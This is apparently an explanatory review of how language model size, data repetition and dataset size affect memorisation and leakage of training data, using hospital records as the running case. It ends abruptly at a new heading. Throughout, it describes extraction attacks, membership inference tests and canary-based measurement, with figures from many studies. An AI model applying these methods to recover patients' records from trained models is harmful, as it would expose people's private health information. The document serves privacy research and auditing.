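# Model size and the leakage of training data from language models trained on patient records

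## What memorisation and leakage mean, and how they are measured

Language models trained on hospital records can store and reproduce parts of those records, which matters when a hospital wants to share the model but not the records. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a fairly small model, on hospital notes and tried to extract patient details from it, but recovered very little. They warned that larger models, such as T5 and GPT-3, would probably leak more.

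Whether the warning was right depends on what counts as a leak and which kind of model is meant.

### The models and their sizes

A language model is a mathematical function that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of longer ones. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and "model size" here means the number of parameters. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the actual tokens in a text, then adjusts the parameters to make those tokens slightly more probable. This procedure does not distinguish between a rule of grammar and a patient's surname, because learning either one makes the text easier to predict.

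Most of the models at issue are trained in several stages. Pretraining uses a very large general collection of text, which for BERT was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. A hospital can then continue the same kind of training on its own raw notes, which is called continued pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task, such as predicting from a discharge summary whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Patient text can enter at either of the later stages. Papers do not always distinguish between continued pretraining and fine-tuning. *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu, 2021), for example, uses "fine-tuned" for models that had further training on raw clinical text.

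BERT is a masked model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and trained the model to fill them in, using the text on both sides of each gap. Its two main sizes have 110 million and 340 million parameters. Masked models are good at classifying text and filling blanks, but they do not naturally write running prose, which makes them awkward to test for recitation.

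GPT-2 and GPT-3 are autoregressive models, which predict the next token from the ones before it. They generate text by adding each predicted token to the text and then predicting the next. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes. Their designs are nearly the same. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight sizes of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters, about as many as the smaller BERT. Each size was trained on 300 billion tokens, drawn unevenly from several sources. An epoch is one full pass over a set of training data, and GPT-3 was trained for 3.4 epochs on Wikipedia but less than half an epoch on its filtered web pages.

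T5 is an encoder-decoder model, with one stack of layers that takes in a text with gaps and another that writes the missing words. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) gives the example "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". The training program replaces "for inviting" and "last" with numbered markers, then trains the model to write the missing words after the matching markers. The baseline version has about 220 million parameters, roughly twice as many as the smaller BERT, because it has two stacks where BERT has one. The largest version has 11 billion.

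T5 and GPT-3 differ from BERT in both size and training task. GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as the larger BERT model. If GPT-3 leaked more training data, its size would be only one possible cause.

### Patient records and the MIMIC databases

Patient records, or electronic health records, contain both free text, such as progress notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports, and timestamped coded events, such as diagnoses, laboratory values and drug doses. A model can learn from a sequence of codes much as it learns from a sequence of words.

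Much of the research on leakage uses records from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, released data on 38,597 adults treated in its intensive care units between 2001 and 2012. An average admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements, so even a short stay produces a long and fairly distinctive record. The successor dataset, released by Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, covers 2008 to 2019 and also includes emergency patients. Version 3.0 held about 365,000 people and 546,000 hospital stays, according to *M3*, a paper on querying such data through language models. The free text is in a companion collection. PhysioNet, the repository that distributes it, lists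 331,794 discharge summaries and about 2.3 million radiology reports.

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts what a hospital may do with protected health information (PHI), which is health information that identifies a person or could reasonably be used to identify one. Under guidance from HHS, the US health department, a laboratory report with a patient's name on it is PHI, but a report that the average member of a health plan is 45 years old is not. A name in a phone book is not PHI either, because nothing ties it to anyone's health.

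Once a hospital has de-identified its records, the privacy rule no longer restricts their use. The hospital can de-identify them by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, small geographic areas and all dates more exact than a year, provided it does not know of a way to identify people from what remains. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. According to the guidance, the risk after either procedure "is not zero".

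The MIMIC teams removed names and shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, so hospital stays in MIMIC-III appear to take place in the 22nd century. In MIMIC-IV notes, three underscores replace each identifier. To get access, researchers must take a course on protecting research subjects and sign a data use agreement, which for MIMIC-III forbids any attempt to identify patients.

De-identification makes MIMIC safe to work with but a slightly odd test of privacy, since a model cannot leak names that were removed from its training data. Lehman and colleagues had to put invented names back into the notes before they could look for them. A model can still store an unusual combination of facts from de-identified text, and that may be enough for someone who already knows a little about the patient to identify them.

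### Three ways to measure

Memorisation occurs when a model stores something specific to a training example that it could not predict from general patterns. Leakage is any information about the training data that people can learn only with access to the model. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. A model may memorise a line that no one ever extracts, and its outputs may reveal that someone was a patient without reproducing any of the notes.

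A model can memorise training data even when developers do not train it for too long. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) found that memorisation began early in training, well before their models reached their best performance on new text.

An invented note will serve to show how researchers measure all this:

*Odile Varga, 58, type 2 diabetes, on insulin, keeps bees.*

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines **extractable** text by splitting a passage of training data into a prefix *p*, which is *k* tokens long, and the continuation *s* that follows it. The continuation is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model, given *p* and always choosing the most probable next token, produces *s* exactly. For example, suppose *p* is "Odile Varga, 58, type 2 diabetes, on" and *s* is "insulin, keeps bees".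 The continuation is extractable if the model writes "insulin, keeps bees", but not if it writes "insulin and is a beekeeper", although a reader would learn the same thing from either output.

The test is strict in this respect but generous in another, because whoever runs it must already have the start of the record, and results depend heavily on how much of it they have. In the main experiments, *s* was 50 tokens long, far longer than the note about Varga. On a sample deliberately weighted towards repeated text, a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of passages with a 50-token prefix and 65% with a 450-token prefix. A hospital auditing its own model can supply such prefixes, but an outsider usually cannot.

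**Membership inference** means working out only whether Varga's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model solely on records of patients at its HIV clinic, knowing that Varga's record was among them reveals the diagnosis.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) set the test up as a game in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. A coin toss decides whether the tester receives a record from the training data or a new one from the same population, and the tester, who can query the model, has to say which it is. The tester usually relies on the model's error, because the model tends to assign a higher probability to text from its training data than to comparable text from elsewhere. Jagannatha and colleagues flagged a snippet of hospital text as a training example whenever the model's error on it fell below the average error on the training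 data. They also averaged the errors over all of a patient's text to test whether that patient's records were in the training data.

The score is the membership advantage:

advantage = Pr[flag | in training] − Pr[flag | not in training]

Suppose the test flags 540 of 1,000 notes from the training data and 470 of 1,000 notes from patients whose records were not in it. The advantage is 0.54 − 0.47 = 0.07. Because of the subtraction, a test that flags every note scores 0, since it cannot distinguish training records from others. With an advantage of 0.07, a flag is weak evidence that a particular patient's note was in the training data, because nearly half of the 1,010 flagged notes are false alarms. But the advantage is an average, and the test may still be nearly always right for a few patients.

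The advantage also changes with the cut-off that the tester picks, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher on the test than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Researchers also use AUROC to compare other pairs of groups, so a value such as 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing which two groups were compared. Lehman and colleagues, for example, used it to measure how well a model's scores separated the conditions a patient had from those the patient did not have.

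A canary is a random marker that a tester adds to the training data. For example, the tester might add a random six-digit code to a patient's note, so that it ends "keeps bees, ref 739204". Knowledge of medicine, language or hospital record-keeping doesn't help a model guess which of the million possible codes was used, so a model that had not trained on the note could do no better than a one-in-a-million chance. If the trained model favours 739204 over other codes, it has memorised it.

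To measure how strongly, the tester ranks all the possible codes by the probability that the model gives them. *The Secret Sharer* turns the rank of the true code into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code)

If 739204 ranks first out of a million, its exposure is about 19.9, the highest possible. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is about 10. A model that has stored nothing is equally likely to rank the true code anywhere in the list, so half the time the exposure will be below 1.

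Carlini and colleagues tried this with the sentence "The random number is 281265017", which they added to about 5 megabytes of financial news before training a small model on the text. The model ranked the true number first out of a billion possible numbers. Yet it rated 0, not 2, as the most probable digit after "The random number is", so letting it finish the sentence would have missed the canary. Researchers still use exposure for this reason. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it to detect slight traces of memorisation when generated text shows none.

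Canaries give clean evidence, but they differ from real records because a random number stands out from its surroundings more than most of what a doctor writes. The tester has to plant them before training begins. They measure how readily a given way of training makes a model store an arbitrary string, but they cannot show which facts about which patients a finished model contains.

### When a correct completion is only a good guess

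Given "type 2 diabetes, on", a model may well write "insulin" (or "metformin") for any patient, because notes about diabetics often continue that way. If it writes "insulin" for Varga, it has the first half of the continuation right, but it may have stored nothing about her. The beekeeping is much harder to guess from other patients' notes, so producing it would be stronger evidence of memorisation.

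Lehman and colleagues encountered this problem with BERT. Its predictions of named patients' conditions beat chance but did worse than ranking conditions by frequency.

To separate memorisation from general medical knowledge, the model's results on patients in the training data can be compared with its results on held-out patients, whose records the developers exclude from training. Suppose the model correctly writes "insulin" for 71 of 100 diabetics in the training data and for 70 of 100 held-out diabetics. Nearly all of its success then comes from general medical knowledge. If it also gives the right hobby for 12 of the diabetics in the training data and none of the held-out diabetics, those 12 are hard to explain except by memorisation. The held-out group has to consist of other patients, not just other notes, because a second note about Varga might also mention the bees.

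Yeom and colleagues argue for this sort of baseline for attribute inference, where someone knows part of a record and uses the model to infer the rest. Comparing training patients with the general population isolates the extra risk people face because their records were used. Comparing guesses made with and without the model would count ordinary medical knowledge as a breach of privacy, because a good medical model improves guesses about everybody, including people whose records were not used to train it.

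Researchers can also keep the text fixed and change the model. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prefixes to GPT-Neo, which had been trained on the passages, and to GPT-2, which had been trained on a different collection. A GPT-Neo model completed 40% of them correctly, while a GPT-2 model of similar size completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. The 6% is roughly what good guessing can achieve on general text. It would probably be higher on hospital notes, which contain templates and stock phrases, so a raw count of correct completions would be a less informative measure of memorisation there.

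Researchers disagree about how much the number of parameters affects memorisation and leakage. Some hold that larger models memorise more of their training data and therefore leak more. Others put more weight on how often a text is repeated and how much training data there is relative to what the model can store. A third group argues that leakage should be measured by what someone could learn about a particular patient only from the model, rather than by exact recall.

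## The view that larger models memorise and leak more

On this view, a model with more parameters stores more of its training text, all else being equal, and people who query it can extract more of that text. The first evidence came from GPT-2, the year before Lehman and colleagues published their test of BERT.

### The first comparison, on GPT-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated 600,000 samples with GPT-2 and looked for passages copied from its training data. They checked 1,800 candidates by hand and confirmed that 604 were copied. Of these, 46 contained the names of people who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details. On average, GPT-2 was only slightly better at predicting its training text than new text, so developers who monitored that difference would have had no warning of the copying.

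To compare model sizes, the team needed text that occurred a known number of times. They found a web page in the training data that listed links to Reddit discussions, one of them 359 times. Each link contains a random six-character code, which works like a canary although nobody planted it. The team prompted three sizes of GPT-2 with the links' shared opening and collected 10,000 continuations from each model.

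The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every link that occurred at least 33 times. A model with 345 million parameters produced about half of them, and the smallest, with 117 million, produced none. When the team supplied the six-character code and searched more thoroughly, the middle model produced four more links and the smallest produced one, the link that occurred 359 times.

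The team reported that the largest model had memorised over 18 times as much as the smallest. *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020), a summary for Google's research blog, gave the figure as 10 times. Neither ratio is very informative, because the smallest model's count was zero or one. The experiment also covered fewer than 30 links, all from one rather odd page. Still, the larger models clearly memorised more, and models 100 times larger than GPT-2 already existed. The team expected leakage to "become even more prevalent" as models grew.

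### The GPT-Neo measurements

Two years later, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues repeated the comparison on about half a million passages. They used GPT-Neo, a family of open autoregressive models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages and code, so the team could check each output against the training text.

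Few passages in the Pile occur hundreds of times, so a random sample would contain almost none of them. For their main sample, the team therefore picked equal numbers of passages from many bands of repetition, such as 1,000 that occurred 6 to 8 times and 1,000 that occurred 724 to 861 times. They did this for each of ten passage lengths. The model had to complete the last 50 tokens of each passage, about 25 words. The team also drew a separate sample of 100,000 passages uniformly at random.

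On the main sample, the share of passages that a model completed rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters:

share for larger model ≈ share for smaller model + 19 × log₁₀(larger size ÷ smaller size)

This relationship is log-linear, meaning that multiplying the model size by a fixed factor always adds the same number of points. Doubling the size adds about 6 points, whether from 200 to 400 million parameters or from 3 to 6 billion. The line accounts for 99.8% of the variation between the models, although it was fitted to only four.

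In one comparison, the smallest model completed 4,812 passages from the training data, and the largest, which was 48 times larger, completed 14,792, about three times as many. The largest model failed on only 293 of the passages that the smallest had completed. One of these came from a web page that broke off at "United Kingdo". The smallest model copied the cut-off word, while the largest wrote "Kingdom", which doesn't match the training data.

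The share of passages completed also rose log-linearly with repetition. Models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times, but the 2.7-billion-parameter model, given 150 tokens of context, completed 53.6% of those that occurred 100 times. Longer prefixes also had a log-linear effect, raising the share from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450. The formula gives the same 32-point increase across the whole range of GPT-Neo sizes.

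The scoring misses some memorised text as well. If two documents begin with the same text and then differ, a model that recites one is marked wrong if the tester expected the other. In one test of passages repeated 100 times, 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data.

Results on the uniform sample were much lower, since most of its text occurs rarely. For passages of 1,000 tokens, the share completed still rose with model size, from 4% for the smallest model to 7% for the largest. These figures are closer to what a tester would find in ordinary training text.

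### Memorisation or better prediction

Larger models are better at predicting all text, including text they have never trained on, so they might complete more passages without having memorised more. One reason to doubt this explanation is that GPT-2 scored only 6% on the main sample, while GPT-Neo scored 40%. An equally important reason is that the score did not rise with model size in GPT-2. If better prediction had caused the GPT-Neo trend, GPT-2 should have shown a similar one.

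The largest GPT-2 model completed 2% of the 1,000-token passages in the uniform sample. Subtracting that from the GPT-Neo scores leaves about 2% for the smallest model and 5% for the largest. The subtraction is rough, because a model with 125 million parameters probably guesses less accurately than one with 1.5 billion, but most of the increase with model size remains.

The GPT-2 comparison stops at 1.5 billion parameters, and good guesses may account for a larger share of completed passages in larger models. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which discounts continuations that would be likely anyway. Larger models completed more passages and also memorised a greater number by this measure, even though each test passage occurred only once in the training data. But memorised passages generally made up a smaller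 share of the completed ones as model size increased. Counts of completed passages therefore exaggerate how fast memorisation grows, at least on that test.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) examines which kinds of text account for the growth in Pythia, another family of open models trained on the Pile. It separates heavily repeated passages and predictable patterns from rare text that a model could not easily reconstruct. Rare text, the category Odile Varga's beekeeping would fall into, made up 4.49% of what the 70-million-parameter model had memorised and 11.34% of what the 12-billion-parameter model had. The total also grew, so the amount of memorised rare text grew faster than its share.

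In both studies, the amount of memorised text increases with model size. One finds a falling share of true memorisation and the other a rising share of rare text. These results may be compatible, despite seeming to conflict, because the studies sort passages differently, and a rare passage can still be easy for a very good model to guess.

### Why larger models memorise faster

Larger models can store more text, and experiments show that they also memorise a passage after fewer exposures to it. Their extra capacity alone does not explain this faster memorisation.

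Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, followed models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters through training. They counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top prediction given the text before it, which is a much easier test than reciting 50 tokens. They then counted how many passes through a collection of Wikipedia articles, about 103 million tokens long, each model needed to predict a given share of the tokens correctly.

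All sizes reached 40% within the first few epochs, probably because a general knowledge of English is enough for that. Reaching 90% takes a great deal of memorisation, and the larger autoregressive models did so in fewer epochs. Among masked models, the smaller ones were faster up to a threshold between 60% and 70%, after which the larger ones overtook them.

The team also checked two other explanations, overfitting and the learning rate. A model overfits when further training makes it worse on new text, and larger models had generally memorised more before this happened. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. When the team held it fixed, larger models still memorised faster.

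Larger models also seemed to forget less. The team trained each model once on a batch of new text, then went back to the usual training data. Accuracy on the batch fell quickly and then levelled off, and it stayed higher in the larger models. Some of that difference may come from better prediction, since a larger model would also score higher on text it had never seen. More directly relevant to patient records, a model with 355 million parameters memorised nouns and numbers well before verbs and adjectives. In a hospital note, the nouns and numbers include names, drugs, doses and dates.

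In these experiments, it is hard to separate memorising a sentence from understanding it, because a model that knows more English needs to store less of the sentence. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, avoided this problem by training models on random strings of zeros and ones, which contain no patterns to learn. They generated 100,000 strings of 100 digits each and showed some far more often than others. They counted a string as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Larger models stored more in total and needed to see the same string fewer times to memorise it.

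The speed also increased during training. Rarer strings reached the 90% mark later, but needed fewer presentations to get there. If *k* is a string's rank by frequency, the number of presentations it needed fell roughly as *k*^(−α). The strings appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*, from which Nguyen and colleagues derived the speed of memorisation at training time *t*:

speed ∝ *t*^β, where β = α / (1 − α)

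In models with 12 layers, α was about 0.7, so β was about 2.3 and doubling the training time made memorisation nearly five times as fast. Models with the same number of layers had about the same exponent whatever their size, but the acceleration lasted longer in larger models.

The models seem to develop a general skill at memorising. Partway through training, the team replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after seeing them once.

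Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that the model's attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, learn to identify the string, while its feed-forward layers store how the string continues. When the team put the old feed-forward layers back into a model that had forgotten the original strings, the model recovered some of them. A larger model has more capacity to pass identifying information between the two parts, so each presentation of a string has more effect.

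Nguyen and colleagues' result on random digits rules out the explanation that larger models memorise faster only because they understand language better. But random digits are very different from hospital notes. With real text, a model has to learn grammar and medicine while it memorises, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether that competition strengthens or weakens the effect of model size.

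Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, examined how models retain rare material between appearances. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and mixed in small artificial puzzles at controlled rates. When they added 100 puzzle examples every 100 training steps, larger models kept more of what they had learnt until the next examples arrived. In a small model, training on ordinary text in between undid that learning.

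Huang and colleagues propose that a large model soon learns common text well enough that further training on it changes little. A small model never learns it that well, so common text keeps overwriting the rare material. If this holds for patient records, a larger model would be more likely to keep the line about Varga's bees until the next epoch. Applying the explanation to records is an inference, because the study used puzzles with rules a model could learn, and there is no such rule for a patient's hobby.

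### Comparisons across model families

Other model families show the same trend as GPT-Neo. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 open models from six families. They gave each model 32 tokens of its own training data and checked whether it wrote the next 32 exactly. In every family, the larger models completed more passages, and the increase was close to log-linear. Their counts for the smallest and largest models they list in each family are below.

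| Family | Parameters | Passages memorised | Increase in size | Increase in passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million to 12 billion | 2,278 to 10,647 | 75 times | 4.7 times |
| OLMo1 | 1 to 7 billion | 5,785 to 11,287 | 7 times | 2.0 times |
| OLMo2 | 1 to 32 billion | 39,219 to 96,284 | 32 times | 2.5 times |
| OLMo3 | 7 to 32 billion | about 164,000 to 245,000 | 4.6 times | 1.5 times |
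| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 22,855 to 31,365 | 4.3 times | 1.4 times |
| StarCoder | 1 to 7 billion | about 427,000 to 525,000 | 7 times | 1.2 times |

The samples differ between families, so the raw counts are comparable only within a row. Even within a family, the count does not always rise steadily. Pythia's rose only from 10,531 at 6.9 billion parameters to 10,647 at 12 billion.

Prose also made up a larger share of the passages that larger models memorised, and computer code a smaller share. In Pythia, the share of prose and other free text grew from 5.5% at 1 billion parameters to 8.6% at 12 billion, and in OpenLLaMA from 21.9% at 3 billion to 28.1% at 13 billion. Clinical notes are mostly free text, so a test dominated by code could understate the effect of model size on how much of them is memorised.

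Memorisation rates differed far more between model families than within them. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, had a rate up to 100 times that of OLMo1. Chen and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to the training data.

Controlled comparisons of Meta's Llama models also found more memorisation in larger models. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters under the same conditions and found that the smaller ones memorised less. They recited passages exactly so rarely that the study had to compare partial overlap instead. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counted the book passages that a model reproduces with at most a few small changes, and found many more for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than for the smaller versions.

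Very large models may memorise training data in a single pass. Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, explored this effect, which they call catastrophic memorisation and describe as a side effect of scale. If the same happened with hospital notes, stopping training after one epoch would offer little protection.

### The OPT models

Carlini and colleagues also report the main counter-example. They gave passages from the Pile to OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters, whose training data overlaps with the Pile. Larger OPT models completed more passages than smaller ones, but the 66-billion-parameter model completed a smaller share than the smallest GPT-Neo, a model less than 1/500 its size.

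Carlini and colleagues offer two possible explanations. OPT's developers removed duplicates from their data before training, and such careful preparation may prevent most memorisation. Alternatively, OPT may have memorised different text from GPT-Neo, because its developers also dropped parts of the Pile and added new sources. In that case, OPT could have memorised a lot of its own training data without the test detecting it. They could not tell which explanation was right because they did not have OPT's training data.

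A hospital would care whether preparation or the change of data explains the result. Cleaning the notes first could offset a large increase in model size if preparation is the reason. If the change of data is the reason, a low score may only mean that the tester used the wrong text.

People who think size drives memorisation can accept either explanation, because size still mattered within the OPT family. But the OPT results limit their claim. Models tend to memorise more when developers enlarge them and keep the rest the same, which gives little basis for ranking unrelated models by size. In their warning, Lehman and colleagues compared BERT with T5 and GPT-3, which differ from it in much more than size. T5 models also memorise more as they grow, but at roughly a tenth of the rate of comparable autoregressive models.

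### Extending the trend to GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as the largest GPT-Neo. Extending the line from the main sample gives:

19 × log₁₀(175 ÷ 6) ≈ 28 percentage points more than the 6-billion-parameter model

The uniform sample gives a much smaller increase. The share of 1,000-token passages rose from 4% to 7% while size grew 48-fold, which is about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase. For GPT-3, that implies:

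7 + 1.8 × log₁₀(175 ÷ 6) ≈ 10% in all

Neither number is a forecast. The 28 points apply to a sample that the researchers deliberately filled with repeated text, so they are not a share of anyone's actual training data. The trend also cannot continue for long. With 450 tokens of context, the largest GPT-Neo already completed 65% of passages. Another 28 points would bring GPT-3 to 93%, and on the same trend a model two or three times its size would complete more than 100%.

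The 10% comes from a more natural sample, but it is calculated from two rounded figures, and rounding alone could put it anywhere from about 8% to 11%. It also includes passages that a good model could guess, and it applies only if the tester already has the 950 tokens before each continuation.

Both calculations treat GPT-3 as an enlarged GPT-Neo, but GPT-3 was trained on different data, and its training covered less than half of its filtered web pages. Even among versions of GPT-3, size alone does not determine how much a model memorises. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) reports that two versions, supposedly of the same size, differed considerably in how much they memorised.

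Carlini and colleagues concluded that the largest models probably memorise many passages that occur only a handful of times in the training data. The models they could test rarely memorised text that occurred just once.

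## The view that repetition and the amount of data matter more than size

People who hold this view accept that a larger model memorises more from the same data. They argue that a model leaks a record if it has room to store the record and trains on it often enough. They therefore think the number of parameters is a poor guide to leakage unless one also knows how much training data there was and how often the record occurred in it. A model with 8 billion parameters trained once on trillions of words may leak less about any one document than a far smaller model trained twenty times on one hospital's notes.

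*Position* (2025) argues that researchers have overstated the privacy threat from word-for-word recall, especially for text that occurs fewer than four times, because developers usually train on vast, varied datasets for very few epochs.

To test the idea, researchers measure a model's capacity, which is the number of bits of training data it can store. One bit can record the answer to one yes-or-no question.

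### Measuring capacity with random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training models on random strings of 64 tokens. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contains 11 bits and each string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. No string helps a model predict another, so a model can do better than chance only by memorising.

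After training, the team calculated how many bits someone who already had the model would need to write the strings down. This depends on the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens. If it gives each one a probability of 1 in 2,048, a string still takes 704 bits and the model has stored nothing. If it gives each one a probability of 1 in 2, the string takes only 64 bits, so the model has stored the other 640:

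bits memorised = bits in the strings − bits still needed with the model

The team then trained the same kind of model on larger and larger sets of strings. At first, the total memorised grew with the data, because the model stored everything. Then it levelled off at the model's capacity. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, this was about 25.1 million bits, the contents of roughly 35,700 strings, or about 3.65 bits per parameter.

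Models with between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters gave similar results, and the team's overall estimate is that they store 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models did not use most of the added precision for storage. These figures are lower bounds because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

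### When the data exceed the capacity

Once the data contain more bits than the model can store, the total it stores stays about the same, so doubling the number of strings roughly halves the bits stored about each.

Memorization is harder to measure in ordinary text, because a model can also learn patterns that many passages share. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token passages of web text, after removing duplicates. To exclude general knowledge, they compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text of the same kind, and counted only the bits the reference model could not account for.

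Memorisation of web text rose with the size of the dataset until the models' capacity was full, and then fell. Beyond that point, the models also became much better at predicting new text. The team's explanation is that a model with no room for individual passages has to use its capacity for what they have in common.

Extraction also declined as the datasets grew. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training passage when given its first 32 tokens. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training passages no more often than passages they had never trained on, so good guessing accounted for all of their apparent recall.

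These are averages, and some passages were exceptions. A model with 20 million parameters, trained past its capacity, still memorised passages full of rare words, mostly in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. It could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. Repetition cannot explain this, because Morris and colleagues had removed the duplicates. A model might also memorise a hospital note with a very rare diagnosis, although they tested only web text.

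### A formula for membership inference

Morris and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts how well membership inference will work. They used the same kind of error cut-off as Jagannatha and colleagues, and scored the test by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of training passages that the test finds. In their setting, guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1:

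F1 = ½ × [1 + c₁ × σ(c₂ × (D/C + c₃))]

Here *D* is the amount of training data and *C* is the model's capacity, which is 3.6 bits times the number of parameters. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The team fitted the constants c₁ = 1.34, c₂ = −0.034 and c₃ = −33.14 to its results.

The paper prints the ratio inverted, as *C/D*. With these constants, *C/D* would give a near-perfect score for an infinitely large dataset, the opposite of what the team describes. With *D/C*, the score starts near 1 for small datasets and falls to 0.5 as the data grow.

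To check the formula, the team used it to choose dataset sizes that should produce particular scores in two larger models. The constants depend on the units of *D*, so it is easier to restate these datasets as bits of capacity per training token:

| Capacity per training token | Predicted F1 | F1 with 124 million parameters | F1 with 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 bits | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
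| 1.1 bits | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 bits | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The two models had the same ratio of capacity to data and behaved alike, although one was more than 12 times larger. This is good evidence for the view, even though the prediction for the middle row was off by as much as 9 points.

Most general-purpose models are far below the bottom row. The version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens:

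8 billion × 3.6 ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits per token

At that ratio, the formula predicts that the test will do no better than guessing.

### Stronger membership tests

A test based on a single cut-off is weak because some passages are easier to predict than others, whether or not the model has trained on them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a much stronger test. For each test they trained 128 reference models, on average half with the passage and half without, and checked which group's errors on the passage were more like the target model's. They trained more than 4,000 reference models in all, which few outsiders could afford, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to those of a typical attack.

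In their main experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models of seven sizes for one epoch, with 20 tokens of web text for each parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, every model therefore had the same capacity per token, 3.6 ÷ 20 = 0.18 bits. If only the ratio of capacity to data mattered, all seven should have been about equally vulnerable, which is roughly what the researchers expected.

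| Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

AUROC did not rise steadily with size, and the largest model was among the least vulnerable. But the results are too uneven for the ratio to be the only factor, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that small differences between training runs may be partly responsible. The results also limit what can be concluded from the formula of Morris and colleagues. It predicts pure guesswork at 0.18 bits per token, but an AUROC of nearly 0.7, though modest, is well above chance.

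When the team trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the test's success rose steadily with model size. Both views predict this result, because a larger model has more capacity per training token when the data is fixed.

Repetition also clearly raised the AUROC. The team trained one model with 44 million parameters on a full dataset once and another on half of it twice, so that both processed the same number of tokens. The AUROC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. In a model with 140 million parameters, it rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten.

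Reducing the data did not always increase the risk, however. When the team trained 140-million-parameter models for a single epoch on between 50,000 and 10 million texts, AUROC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million texts and was below 0.7 at both extremes. One pass over a very small dataset is probably too little training for a model to store much of it. A small dataset seems risky mainly when developers train on it for many epochs, which they usually do.

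Of the 1,000 passages that the test rated most likely to be training data, 713 were, but Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of them. They estimated that extracting even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Planted text in the Hubble models

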